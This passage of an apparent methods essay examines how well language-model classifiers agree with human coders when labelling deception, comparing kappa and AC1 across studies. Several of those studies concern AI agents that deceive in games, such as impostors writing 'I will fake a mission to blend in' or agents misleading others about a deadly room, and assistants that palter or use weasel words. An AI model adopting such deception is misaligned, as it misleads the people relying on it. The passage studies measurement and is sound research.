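Another classifier, which predicted how many people would judge a news event "certainly accurate", did less well. Its rater equivalence was only 0.48, which means it was about as informative as asking one person to judge half of the events. People chose "certainly accurate" about 80% of the time, so a program that always gave this label would have agreed with them about 80% of the time. But its rater equivalence would have been zero, because it would have given no information about which events people doubted.

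The Among Us data had only two coders, so setting aside one coder's label leaves a panel of one. The data could therefore show only whether Gemini was worth more or less than one person. Testing whether a classifier is worth three people would take at least four labels on each item.

### Evidence from 14 replicated studies

The most direct evidence that this happens with current language models and real texts comes from political science. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) replicated text-classification tasks from 14 published studies. For each study, the researchers drew 100 texts at random and wrote a codebook for one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text was about taxes or whether it used moral rhetoric. The three authors and 13 language models labelled the texts separately with the same codebook. The authors didn't train together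 or discuss difficult cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked.

They divided the studies into two groups of seven according to how well the people agreed, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Human–human alpha | Model–human alpha, 12 of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

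In the seven studies where people agreed least, every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, agreed with people at least slightly more than people agreed with each other. In the other seven, the models' results varied, and most were below the human level. This is roughly what the independent-error calculation predicts for classifiers of similar quality. When coders make few mistakes, a classifier has to be extremely accurate to agree with them more than they agree with each other, and even a perfect one can only exceed their agreement by a little.

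In the group with lower agreement, two people gave the same label to about 75% of texts on average, close to the 73% in the Among Us study. Alpha was low even though people agreed on most texts, partly because some categories were rare. Two coders can therefore agree on three quarters of labels and still leave a good classifier a lot of room to do better.

Nakamura and colleagues scored the models against individual people, so the result doesn't depend on comparing models with a cleaner reference. When they scored the models against the majority vote of the three people instead, the models' alphas rose by 0.08 on average. Comparing the models' majority vote with individual people raised alpha by 0.07. The similar gains suggest that both people and models have individual quirks that cancel out in a vote. Nakamura and colleagues caution that a vote may also override a defensible minority interpretation.

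Human labels varied in quality too. The researchers recruited 165 crowd workers to label 20 texts from each study. The crowd workers agreed with the three authors less than the models did, on both the easier and harder tasks. High agreement with careful people is therefore an achievement for a classifier, because many human coders don't reach it.

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the human benchmark was weaker than one a good coding team would provide. They showed how much this can matter by rewriting the codebook for one study, in which coders judged whether advisers were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. With clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, human–human alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several of the better models reached between 0.54 and 0.64, close to the human level but not above it. When a classifier beats human–human agreement, the reason may be vague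 instructions as much as a good classifier.

Nakamura and colleagues also found that people and models had trouble with the same texts. They checked whether two people agreed about a text, then compared the models with the third person. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the third person on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and on 66% when the other two disagreed. In the remaining studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

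This pattern fits the version of the independent-error model with a pool of coders, where some texts divide people and others don't, but not the simplest version, in which every text is equally hard. Nakamura and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the texts and the codebooks are ambiguous, and the improvement after they rewrote one codebook supports that interpretation. But people and models could also have misread some texts in the same way. High agreement is a sign of accuracy only if the classifier and the coders don't share errors, and the replications had no ground truth to test this.

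## How can a poor classifier produce the same figures?

A program that gives every utterance the same label can agree with two people more often than they agree with each other. This happens when the coders use that label for most of what they read. Suppose two coders label 50 utterances as follows. (The numbers are invented, and to keep the table small, everything that isn't equivocation is falsification.)

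| | Coder B: equivocation | Coder B: falsification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: equivocation | 36 | 7 | 43 |
| Coder A: falsification | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 43 | 7 | 50 |

The coders agree on 36 utterances, or 72%, all of which they labelled equivocation. Each coder labelled seven other utterances falsification, but they never picked the same one. Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 76% of utterances, so kappa is about −0.16, slightly worse than chance.

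A program that always answers "equivocation" agrees with each coder on 43 utterances, or 86%. Its kappa with each of them is 0, because a coder who uses the label 86% of the time would match the program that often by chance.

These are almost the published Among Us figures of 73% and 86%. With 44 utterances instead of 50, they can match exactly. If both coders chose equivocation on 32 utterances and each chose falsification on a different six, the coders would agree with each other on 73% and the program would agree with each coder on 86%. The published percentages therefore can't rule out that Gemini behaved like the program, though they don't show that it did.

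Some evidence suggests that Gemini did better than that. It used other labels for about 9% of utterances in the full set, which would be about four in a sample of 50. If it had placed those four at random among the utterances in the table, its average agreement with the coders would have been about 80%. It could still have reached 86% if all four fell on utterances that the coders split on and matched the coder who hadn't chosen equivocation. But the gap between 80% and 86% is only three utterances, so luck could also explain the difference.

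How much of Gemini's 86% a constant answer can explain depends on how often the coders used the label.

| Coders' average share for equivocation | Agreement from always answering "equivocation" | Gemini's lead over that | Kappa between the coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 0 points | −0.06 |
| 80% | 80% | 6 points | 0.22 |
| 70% | 70% | 16 points | 0.44 |
| 60% | 60% | 26 points | 0.54 |

To calculate the kappas, we assume that the coders agree on 73% of utterances, use equivocation equally often and spread their remaining labels evenly over the other three categories. In the bottom row, Gemini would be a very good classifier working from reasonably consistent human labels. In the top row, we could learn little from either Gemini's labels or the coders'.

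In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) had language models assemble stories from fragments of human-written books, then asked three people and GPT-4.1 whether each of 30 stories fitted its writing prompt. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer for all 30 stories and matched the majority of the people on 97% of them. The people said yes about 92% of the time, and their agreement with each other, measured by a version of kappa for several coders, was only 0.04.

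These figures are consistent with eight "no" answers out of 90. Two people would then have agreed on about 84% of stories, and GPT-4.1 would have agreed with any one person on about 91%. GPT-4.1 may well have been right about nearly every story, since most probably fit their prompts. But the majority rejected only one story, and GPT-4.1 accepted it, so the test provides no evidence that it could recognize a story that didn't fit.

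### How lopsided the coders' labels could have been

Two people who both use a label very often cannot disagree very much. If coder A gives a label to a share s_A of the items and coder B gives it to a share s_B, then A leaves it off 1 − s_A of them and B leaves it off 1 − s_B. Even if they never leave it off the same item, both use it on all the rest. Therefore

agreement ≥ s_A + s_B − 1

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, describe two raters who each give a positive rating 90% of the time. They can disagree on at most 20% of cases, so 80% agreement, which sounds respectable, is the lowest possible. The coders in the invented table also have the lowest possible agreement, since 0.86 + 0.86 − 1 = 0.72.

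This overlap rule limits how often the Among Us coders could have chosen equivocation. They agreed on 73% of the sample, so their two shares add up to at most 173%, and their average share was at most 86.5%. This is also the ceiling on Gemini's average agreement with them. The two limits match because a constant program's average agreement with two coders is their average share for its label, and no program can exceed the ceiling.

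The rule also shows why readers shouldn't estimate the missing human–human kappa by assuming that the coders used the labels in the same proportions as Gemini. Their 73% observed agreement is too low for that to be true. Gemini's 91.2% for equivocation and its published shares for the other labels give a chance agreement of 83.6%, so the kappa would be about −0.65, which would suggest that the coders systematically contradicted each other. Two coders with those shares could not have a kappa below about −0.07.

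Gemini may have given almost every utterance the same speech-act label. Milkowski and Weninger report that 98% of utterances in the full set were directives, or attempts to get someone else to do something. If Gemini used that label as often in the 50-utterance check, its average agreement of 72% with people implies that people used it for only 70% to 74% of the sample. A program that always answered "directive" would then have scored about the same as Gemini, and Gemini would have labeled as directives many utterances that people put in other categories.

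However, Gemini may have used the label less often in the check. When the researchers ran it three times on the full set, it gave only 40.9% of utterances the same speech-act label every time. If each run had labelled 98% of utterances as directives, all three would have agreed on at least 94%, so at least one run must have used the label much less often. Milkowski and Weninger don't explain how the 98% relates to the three runs.

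### The dispute over kappa

Kappa gives no credit to a program that always gives the same label, which seems right, but some statisticians distrust it when one label dominates. In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti pointed out that kappa can be very low even when two people almost always agree, which became known as the kappa paradox. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners rated 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 of them, or 88%, but 52 of those agreements were on "yes", and kappa was 0.18. Rearranging the data so that 27 of the 53 agreements were on "yes" and 26 on "no" raised kappa to 0.77.

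Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, considers such low kappa values a flaw in the statistic. He describes two raters who both say yes about 118 of 125 people and disagree about the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of the people, but kappa is about −0.02. Gwet expects raters like these to be highly reliable.

In his view, kappa overestimates chance agreement because its formula allows for guessing on every item. He assumes instead that raters guess on some items and are certain, and correct, on the rest. Agreement by chance can then happen only when at least one rater guesses, and with two labels a guess produces agreement half the time. Researchers can't observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from the label shares. Evenly divided labels suggest a lot of guessing and lopsided labels suggest little. If q is the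 two raters' average share for one of the labels, his estimate of chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), which gives the coefficient he calls AC1:

AC1 = (p_o − 2q(1 − q)) / (1 − 2q(1 − q))

For the 125 people, AC1 is 0.94, almost the same as percent agreement.

Vach and Gerke object that 2q(1 − q) is the probability that two independent raters with the same label shares would *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. At the same percent agreement, more lopsided labels lower kappa but raise AC1. In their example of two raters who each say yes 90% of the time and agree as little as possible, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

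A second pair of invented coders also agree on 36 of 50 utterances, but they use the two labels equally often. They agree on 18 equivocations and 18 falsifications, and each coder labels the other 14 utterances as seven equivocations and seven falsifications. A good classifier gives the shared label on all 36 and matches each coder on seven of the other 14, so it agrees with each of them on 43.

| | Lopsided labels, constant program | Balanced labels, good classifier |
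|---|---|---|
| Human–human agreement | 72% | 72% |
| Model–human agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Human–human kappa | −0.16 | 0.44 |
| Model–human kappa | 0 | 0.72 |
| Human–human AC1 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Model–human AC1 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The percentages are identical in the two cases. Kappa is much higher for the good classifier, while AC1 is higher for the program that ignores the text. That program's AC1 of 0.84 would count as "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Vach and Gerke argue against applying that scale to AC1, because Landis and Koch designed it for kappa and AC1 tends to be larger. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could be useful with its own scale.

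Kappa depends heavily on a few items when one label is rare. If the first pair of coders had agreed on two of their seven falsifications instead of none, their agreement would have risen from 72% to 80% and their kappa from −0.16 to 0.17. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that Konstantinidis, Le and Gao (2022) found in simulations that AC1 often varies less than kappa from sample to sample, and that they recommend it when labels are skewed and samples are small. But a stable coefficient is useful only if it measures the right thing. *Multi-Label Agreement* also points out that nobody observes "chance" agreement directly, because it always comes from a model of how people would otherwise have labelled the items. Switching coefficients changes that model, and therefore changes what is being measured.

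Lopsided labels also make it harder to interpret the one kappa reported for the deception labels, the 0.83 between repeated runs of Gemini. The labels matched on 87.8% to 96.9% of utterances, depending on which two runs Milkowski and Weninger compared. If every run used the labels in the published proportions, those rates correspond to kappas of 0.26 and 0.81. The 0.83 therefore probably describes the two runs that agreed best, and Gemini may have been noticeably less consistent in the other comparisons.

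Some researchers report both kappa and AC1 alongside percent agreement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a paper on tracking AI harms through social media comments, does this for two annotators who checked the output of each stage of its system. They judged most outputs correct, and kappa fell to 0.000 in subsets where one annotator always gave the more common answer. The paper attributes the low kappas to the skewed labels and concludes from AC1 and percent agreement that the annotators were reliable. They may have been, but the labels of an annotator who approved everything don't show whether that annotator could spot an error.

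If both labellers use only one label, kappa is undefined, because chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides by zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026), in which two models label research papers, has a similar problem with a group of papers that all belong to one category by design. It reports only percent agreement and AC1 for that group. For the rest of its data, it reports percent agreement, AC1 and kappa separately for each label.

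Separate results for each category are more informative than any single coefficient. In the first invented table, when one coder chose equivocation, the other did too on 36 of 43 utterances (84%), but when one chose falsification, the other never did. Readers can see that the coders have no shared idea of falsification, whether they prefer kappa or AC1. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which extends kappa to cases where an item can belong to several categories, also recommends checking kappa for each category, because a poor result in one category can be hard to see in the total.

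The most useful table for the Among Us sample would list how many utterances each coder labeled falsification or concealment and how Gemini labeled them. Even with very few such utterances, it would show whether Gemini agreed with people on anything besides equivocation.

### Mistakes that people and models share

You could spot a constant program from a table like that, but not a classifier that makes the same mistakes as the coders, because those mistakes look like correct matches. Resnick and colleagues' example, in which human labels are right 90% of the time, shows how much this can matter. The following three classifiers would get the same score on 100 statements, each either deceptive or honest.

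| | Perfect classifier | Some shared mistakes | All human mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mistakes it repeats | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Mistakes it makes elsewhere | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Agreement with human labels | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 90% | 80% |

Each human mistake that a classifier repeats adds a match with the human labels, which offsets one mistake elsewhere. If the classifier's mistakes were independent of the human ones, only a perfect classifier could reach 90% agreement. One with 80% accuracy would agree with the human labels on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of statements. Repeating the human mistakes raises its agreement by 16 points, to 90%.

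Resnick and colleagues describe a method by Lam and Stork (2003) that estimates a classifier's true accuracy from its agreement with imperfect human labels. The method assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent of the human labelers' mistakes, which Resnick and colleagues consider generally unsafe. Without some assumption about how the mistakes are related, the 90% is compatible with any accuracy between 80% and 100%.

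Adding more coders doesn't necessarily help. Voting cancels individual slips, but it reinforces mistakes that most people make. Resnick and colleagues show that scoring two classifiers against one coder's labels can rank them correctly even when scoring them against the labels of a panel of three reverses the order.

In the Among Us study, the two coders and Gemini may all have made some of the same mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 utterances are honest but tentative remarks, and both coders and Gemini label them equivocation. All three agree on those 20, so the percentages, the kappas and the per-category table are the same as if the labels were correct.

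Shared mistakes of this kind are plausible because coders and classifiers often work from the same definitions. If neither can determine whether vague wording misleads anyone, both may label it equivocation based on the wording alone. The study's example of an uninterpretable utterance, "I uh think maybe?", is vague and non-committal enough that a coder could easily label it equivocation. Language models also learn from human writing, and may pick up common beliefs about how liars talk.

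Models appear to rely on such cues. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) analyzed the reasons that language models gave when judging whether people were lying. The models often treated vagueness, indirect answers, and filler words such as "uh" and "um" as signs of deception, even in informal speech, where honest people use them too. In one set of recordings, a model cited the speaker's justifications as a reason for its verdict in eight cases. It called all eight deceptive and was right about five.

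Models can also mistake deceptive texts for truthful ones. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that when a language model made this error, it often cited the text's honest tone, emotional expression or consistency. It tended to treat factual accuracy as honesty and rarely considered whether the writer meant to deceive. A coder working from a transcript could make the same mistake when reading a plain, specific alibi.

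These two studies show that models misread certain cues, but they don't show that human coders misread them on the same statements. *RogueAI* (2026) suggests that models and people can differ. In the study's game, players talked with two AI agents and tried to work out which one had permission to deceive them. The players were right 56.6% of the time, while a simple statistical classifier reached 75.6% using only word counts and the frequency of hedges, question marks and ellipses. Hedging helped to identify the deceptive agent, but the players made little use of it.

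That result is some evidence against the idea that people and programs are always misled by the same surface features, and it shows that relying on hedges isn't always a mistake. But the classifier in *RogueAI* learned from games in which the researchers knew which agent was deceptive, and a language model given a list of definitions has no such feedback. Unlike the Among Us coders, the players also had no definition that would lead them to look for vague wording.

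The 14 replicated political science studies also suggest that people and models find many of the same texts difficult, but the studies had no ground truth to separate shared mistakes from ambiguity. To measure shared mistakes directly, researchers need statements they know to be true or false, labeled by both coders and classifiers. They can then count how often the classifier gave the same wrong label on the statements the coders got wrong.

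## What do other studies of deception labels find, and which human label do they compare with?

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, report a much larger gap between people and a classifier than the Among Us study does. They examined answers from AI assistants that try to persuade without regard for the truth, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to check each answer for four features:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent, persuasive wording with no substance.
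- Paltering is the use of true statements that mislead by leaving out key facts.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers, such as "may" and "some", and appeals to unnamed experts.
- Unverified claims are confident statements without evidence.

Weasel words resemble equivocation, and paltering is a kind of concealment. An answer can have any combination of the four features.

To test o3-mini, Liang and colleagues drew 30 scenarios at random from a set of 2,400 and recruited 1,200 people online. Ten people judged each feature in each scenario, and each person made only one judgment. They read a definition of the feature, saw the user's question and the assistant's answer, and said whether the answer had it.

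| | Human–human alpha | o3-mini and human majority, kappa | o3-mini and human majority, percent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 0.41 | 70% |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 0.39 | 70% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 0.21 | 83% |

All four alphas are far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. But o3-mini's kappa on unverified claims is at the top of Landis and Koch's "substantial" range.

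The gap looks larger than it is because alpha measures how well individual people agree with each other, while the other two columns measure how well o3-mini agrees with the majority vote of ten people.

### From a vote of ten back to one person

By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging ten people's labels raises alpha from 0.18 to about 0.69 for unverified claims, and from 0.03 to about 0.24 for weasel words. So the panel's label for unverified claims was fairly reliable even though no single person's was, but its label for weasel words was still poor.

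Spearman's formula for random error gives a rough estimate of how well o3-mini would agree with one person instead of the panel. For unverified claims, the formula multiplies o3-mini's agreement with the panel by √(0.18 / 0.69), or about 0.51.

| | Two people | o3-mini and one person (estimate) | Highest possible for any classifier and one person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
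| Paltering | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

These estimates treat kappa as a correlation and the vote as an average, and they come from only 30 scenarios. They are probably a little low, because a vote is less reliable than an average. But they show how much of the gap came from the panel. On three of the features, o3-mini would agree with a person only slightly more than another person would. On unverified claims, its agreement is still much higher than another person's and close to the highest possible value, so it seems to have been very good at that task.

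### A majority that hides disagreement

Weasel words have the second-highest percent agreement in the study and the lowest kappa. Liang and colleagues attribute the low kappa to one answer being much more common than the other, "rather than significant disagreement" between o3-mini and people. The published figures allow a check. Agreement of 83.3% means 25 matches out of 30, and a kappa of 0.211 then implies chance agreement of

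(0.833 − 0.211) / (1 − 0.211) = 0.789

With 30 scenarios, this is possible only if either o3-mini or the human majority gave the more common answer (presumably yes) 25 times and the other gave it 28 times. A program that always answered yes would have matched the majority on 83% of scenarios, the same as o3-mini, if the majority answered yes 25 times, and on 93% if it answered yes 28 times.

The other three features had more evenly divided labels. The same calculation shows that a constant answer could have matched the majority on at most 63% of scenarios. So o3-mini's 90% on unverified claims is well above that limit, but its 70% on the other two features could be as little as two scenarios better than a constant answer.

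A majority vote can give most items the same label even when people barely agree. In the example from Resnick and colleagues, where 60% of people would say yes to every item, a program that always says yes scores higher against the vote of a larger panel. If the panel has an even number of people, the program's score also depends on how the researchers count ties.

| Human label | Agreement from always answering "yes" |
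|---|---|
| One person's label | 60% |
| Vote of 10, ties count as no | 63% |
| Vote of 10, ties count as yes | 83% |
| Vote of 101 | 98% |

Liang and colleagues counted ties as "yes". In this example, ten coders split evenly about one time in five, so the rule for ties changes the program's score by 20 points. An odd number of coders would have prevented ties.

The 83% in the table also corresponds to 25 yes votes out of 30. People who said yes 60% of the time regardless of what they read could therefore have produced the majority labels for weasel words. The alpha of 0.03 suggests that the actual annotators behaved much like this.

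### Scenarios on which nearly everyone agreed

Liang and colleagues also looked separately at the scenarios where at least eight of the ten people gave the same answer. In these scenarios, o3-mini matched the majority every time on all four features, which they take as evidence that the model is reliable where people clearly agree.

The paper doesn't report how many scenarios met this standard, but there can't have been more than the total number of matches, which was 21 for empty rhetoric, 21 for paltering, 27 for unverified claims and 25 for weasel words. The numbers were probably much smaller. If the share of people who say yes varies smoothly across scenarios, alphas of 0.11 to 0.18 imply that about 9 to 11 of the 30 scenarios would qualify for each of the first three features.

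A perfect score on ten scenarios is weak evidence, since a classifier that matches people 75% of the time on such scenarios would get one about once in 18 attempts. If ten scenarios qualified for empty rhetoric, o3-mini also matched the majority on only 11 of the remaining 20, about as often as a coin toss would.

The result for weasel words is even weaker. The reconstructed counts imply that o3-mini and the majority agreed on the rarer answer in only one scenario. A kappa of 1 normally requires both answers to appear, so the perfect kappa probably depends on that scenario.

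### Asking people whether the model is right

In a follow-up, Liang and colleagues showed 300 people o3-mini's verdicts along with its reasoning and asked whether they agreed. Ten people reviewed each of 30 scenarios. On average, 96% agreed about empty rhetoric, 92% about paltering, 90% about weasel words and 89% about unverified claims. A majority agreed with o3-mini in every case.

These figures are higher than any classifier could have reached against the labels in the main study. The alphas in that study imply that two people gave the same answer about 53% to 60% of the time. With that rate as p in the ceiling formula, (1 + p) / 2, a classifier could agree with individuals at most about 80% of the time on average. Unless the follow-up scenarios were much easier, the explanations must have changed people's answers.

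Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations probably caused anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen, and that the follow-up can't show whether people would reach the same verdict on their own. It was designed to test whether people accept o3-mini's judgments when they see its explanations, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong label could get the same approval. The same problem affects any study in which coders review a model's labels instead of assigning their own first.

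### When to score against one coder at a time

Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a classifier against one coder at a time when people can legitimately differ. They also recommend it when a correct label exists but obvious mistakes do more harm than borderline ones. Their example is a platform that removes abusive comments, where missing a violation that 90% of people would recognize is worse than missing one that only 60% would. Scoring against individuals reflects this difference, because the first mistake lowers the classifier's agreement on that comment from 90% to 10%, while the second lowers it from 60% to 40%. If the classifier is scored against a large panel's vote instead, each mistake counts as one error.

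The advice doesn't apply if there is a correct label and every mistake is equally harmful. Researchers should then score the classifier against ground truth, at least on a subset of the items. If no ground truth is available, Resnick and colleagues find no method they can justify, because no fixed panel size is sure to give the same score as ground truth would. They consider this situation uncommon.

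It may be more common in research that counts lies. Whether a player was in Medbay is a matter of fact, and a mislabelled alibi changes the count by one, however obvious the mistake. Researchers can check the label directly against a game log, but they have no good method if they have only a transcript. For equivocation, if reasonable people can disagree about how vague a sentence must be to mislead, averaging over individual coders is a sensible choice, and the Among Us study probably did this.

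### Four studies with higher human agreement

Four studies from 2026 found much higher agreement between people than Liang and colleagues did. Cai and colleagues had experts judge a model's answers to prompts that pushed it to deceive, and Ahn and colleagues labelled impostors' acts in their Minecraft version of Among Us.

In *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud*, Wen, Ogot and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to find 11 manipulation tactics in victims' reports of online fraud. The tactics include posing as an official, setting a deadline and showing off other people's supposed profits.

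*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which four AI agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it. The fourth is a "death room", and only one agent knows which room that is. The researchers classified whether that agent warned the others, misled them or kept quiet.

| | Sample and labels | Coders | What the coders could use | Human–human agreement | Model–human agreement |
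|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 30 answers, four yes-or-no features | Ten members of the public per judgment | Question and answer | Alpha 0.03 to 0.18 | Kappa 0.21 to 0.80, against a majority vote |
| Cai and colleagues | 600 answers, deceptive or not | Two experts on deception by language models | Scenario, with the facts stated | Kappa 0.84 | No kappa; ranking score of 0.94 against agreed labels |
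| Ahn and colleagues | 48 games, 23 kinds of act | Two developers of the game | Full game logs | Kappa 0.79 | Kappa 0.71 |
| Wen and colleagues | 228 reports, 11 tactics | Two co-authors trained in digital forensics | Victim's report | Average kappa 0.68 | Average kappa 0.69 |
| Casey and colleagues | 24 games, eight categories | Three annotators | Messages and moves | Alpha 0.71 | 85% on average over the coders |

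None of the four 2026 studies gives an agreement figure for the choice between falsification, concealment and equivocation, although Cai and colleagues used these categories to define deception.

The model–human column also mixes several measures. Cai and colleagues' ranking score, usually called AUROC, is the chance that their system gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. It doesn't measure how closely the system agrees with either expert.

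Casey and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement between people but percent agreement between people and their classifier. Grouping the categories into honest, deceptive and mixed allows a rough conversion. With this grouping, the three coders had an alpha of 0.76, and the classifier matched them on 91% of games on average. In the full set, 73% of games were deceptive and about 20% were honest. With those shares, an alpha of 0.76 means that two coders agreed on about 90% of games. The classifier therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, since a one-point difference is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 24.

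Ahn and colleagues' classifier, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, even though the researchers chose it partly because it had the highest kappa of five models on the same 48 games. The other four scored between 0.55 and 0.68, and choosing the best of five tends to make the winner look slightly better than it is. On two other games, played by different agents, its kappa was 0.62 and the human–human kappa was 0.83, so the gap widened from 0.08 to 0.20. But two games are very few, and Ahn and colleagues suggest that these were harder for models to label.

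It is also unclear how many games the human figure of 0.79 covers. Ahn and colleagues write that both developers annotated all 48 games, but when they explain the calculation, they say the second developer's labels were available for only 10.

In the fraud study, Haiku on average agreed with people as much as they agreed with each other, but it agreed with them more on five tactics and less on six.

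| Tactic | Human–human kappa | Model–human kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to represent an authority | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Demanding further payments | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Promising unrealistic returns | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Using false credentials or documents | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Vanishing after payment | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Threats | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Citing other people's success | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Moving to a private channel | 0.67 | 0.69 |
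| Setting deadlines | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Giving something to create an obligation | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Building rapport | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The case for using Haiku is stronger for counting threats than for counting deadlines, but the average of 0.69 doesn't show this difference.

### Why do people agree in some studies and not in others?

Cai, Ahn and Wen and their colleagues all used coders with specialist knowledge, while Liang and colleagues used members of the public who spent about five minutes on one scenario. Expertise probably helps, but the expert coders also had more information or more detailed instructions, so comparing the studies can't separate these causes. Comparisons within a study are more useful because the coders stay the same.

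Cai and colleagues' experts labelled 120 answers in each of five areas.

| | Experts' agreement | Experts' kappa | Ranking score of the *DECOR* system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 97% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Healthcare | 96% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Social interaction | 94% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Entertainment | 94% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Education | 78% | 0.55 | 0.89 |

Education accounts for a fifth of the answers but more than half of the experts' disagreements (26 of 49). Cai and colleagues explain that the experts found it hard to distinguish strategic equivocation from the simplification normal in teaching. Of the education answers, 42.5% were deceptive, so lopsided labels can't explain the disagreement. The same two experts, using the same definitions, agreed much less when honest speakers had a good reason to be imprecise. *DECOR* also did worst in education, though by a much smaller margin.

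That is a warning for studies of Among Us, where honest players can have good reasons to be vague too.

Some labels are much easier to assign when the coder has access to the facts. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, a marketing manager wants to make a discount on headphones look large, and the prompt includes the fact that similar products cost about $80. Anyone who has read the prompt can tell that a much higher "original price" is false. The logs of Ahn and colleagues' games include private notes in which impostors state their purpose, such as "I will fake a mission to blend in and avoid suspicion." A coder who has read that note hardly has to infer intent.

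Liang and colleagues' participants had no such help, although some of the assistants had information that the user couldn't see. A person judging paltering may not have known what the answer left out. But missing facts can't fully explain the low agreement in that study, because people agreed even less about weasel words, which are visible in the text. Most product advice contains a "may" or a "could", so people had to decide how many were too many without guidance from the definition.

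Casey and colleagues avoided this kind of decision by writing very specific rules. A coder first rates how much the informed agent revealed on a four-level scale, from nothing to naming the death room. The coder then checks for listed acts, such as proposing that another agent go there or calling a safe room deadly. These two answers determine the category. For example, an agent that says it has "a bad feeling" about the room counts as having given a hint, even if the remark sounds evasive.

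Their rules also count silence as deception, which not everyone would accept. Detailed rules can make coders consistent by settling a disputed question in advance. Wen and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale. If a fraudster freezes a victim's money and demands a fee to release it, that counts as a demand for further payment, or as a threat if the fraudster also mentions legal action.

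Ahn and colleagues' two coders started without a shared list of labels. One listed 23 kinds of deceptive act and the other 28. They matched the two lists, merged finer categories into broader ones and dropped a category that only the second coder had used. Merging categories tends to raise agreement, because disagreements within a merged category no longer count.

An outside PhD student later made a third list from five of the games. Eight of the 23 acts, including false alibis and invented eyewitness accounts, had close counterparts on that list. But it only partly covered one of the two kinds of equivocation and didn't include the other, which never occurred in those games. This is slight evidence that observers recognize false claims as a category more readily than evasive ones.

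Rare labels also lower kappa, as the fraud study shows. The two tactics with the lowest human–human kappas, building rapport and creating an obligation, each had fewer than 30 positive cases among the 228 reports, and Wen and colleagues caution that kappa is unstable with so few. Still, a kappa of 0.48 reflects real disagreement. If each coder had found rapport-building in 25 reports, they would have agreed on about 90% of all reports, but only about 13 of one coder's 25 would also have been among the other's.

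### An average can hide unequal coders

Scoring a classifier against individual coders solves some of the problems with a majority vote, but researchers lose information if they publish only the average score. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this, although it is not about deception. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to rate other models' answers about government restrictions on people's rights, on a five-point scale from strongly rejecting a restriction to strongly endorsing it.

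Two people also rated 100 of the answers. They chose the same point on 56% of them and were within one point of each other on 95%, with a kappa of 0.43. Samway and colleagues were confident in GPT-4.1 because only four of its ratings differed from either person's by two points or more. That rules out frequent large errors, but a tendency to rate one point too high can still matter a lot on a five-point scale.

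With 56% agreement between the coders, GPT-4.1's average agreement with them could be at most 78%. An average of 71%, for example, could mean that GPT-4.1 matched each coder on 71% of answers, or that it matched the first on 80% and the second on 62%. In the second case, it would be using the scale much more like the first coder. If the first coder also tended to choose higher numbers, the study would report more support for restrictions than if GPT-4.1 had resembled the second coder.

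In the Among Us data, a classifier that copied one of the two coders perfectly would agree with that coder on 100% of labels and with the other on 73%. Its average would be 86.5%, which is the ceiling. Gemini's 86% could therefore mean that it matched both coders equally well, or that it labeled almost exactly as one of them did. Reporting its agreement with each coder separately would have shown which was closer to the truth.

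## What does agreement between models show?

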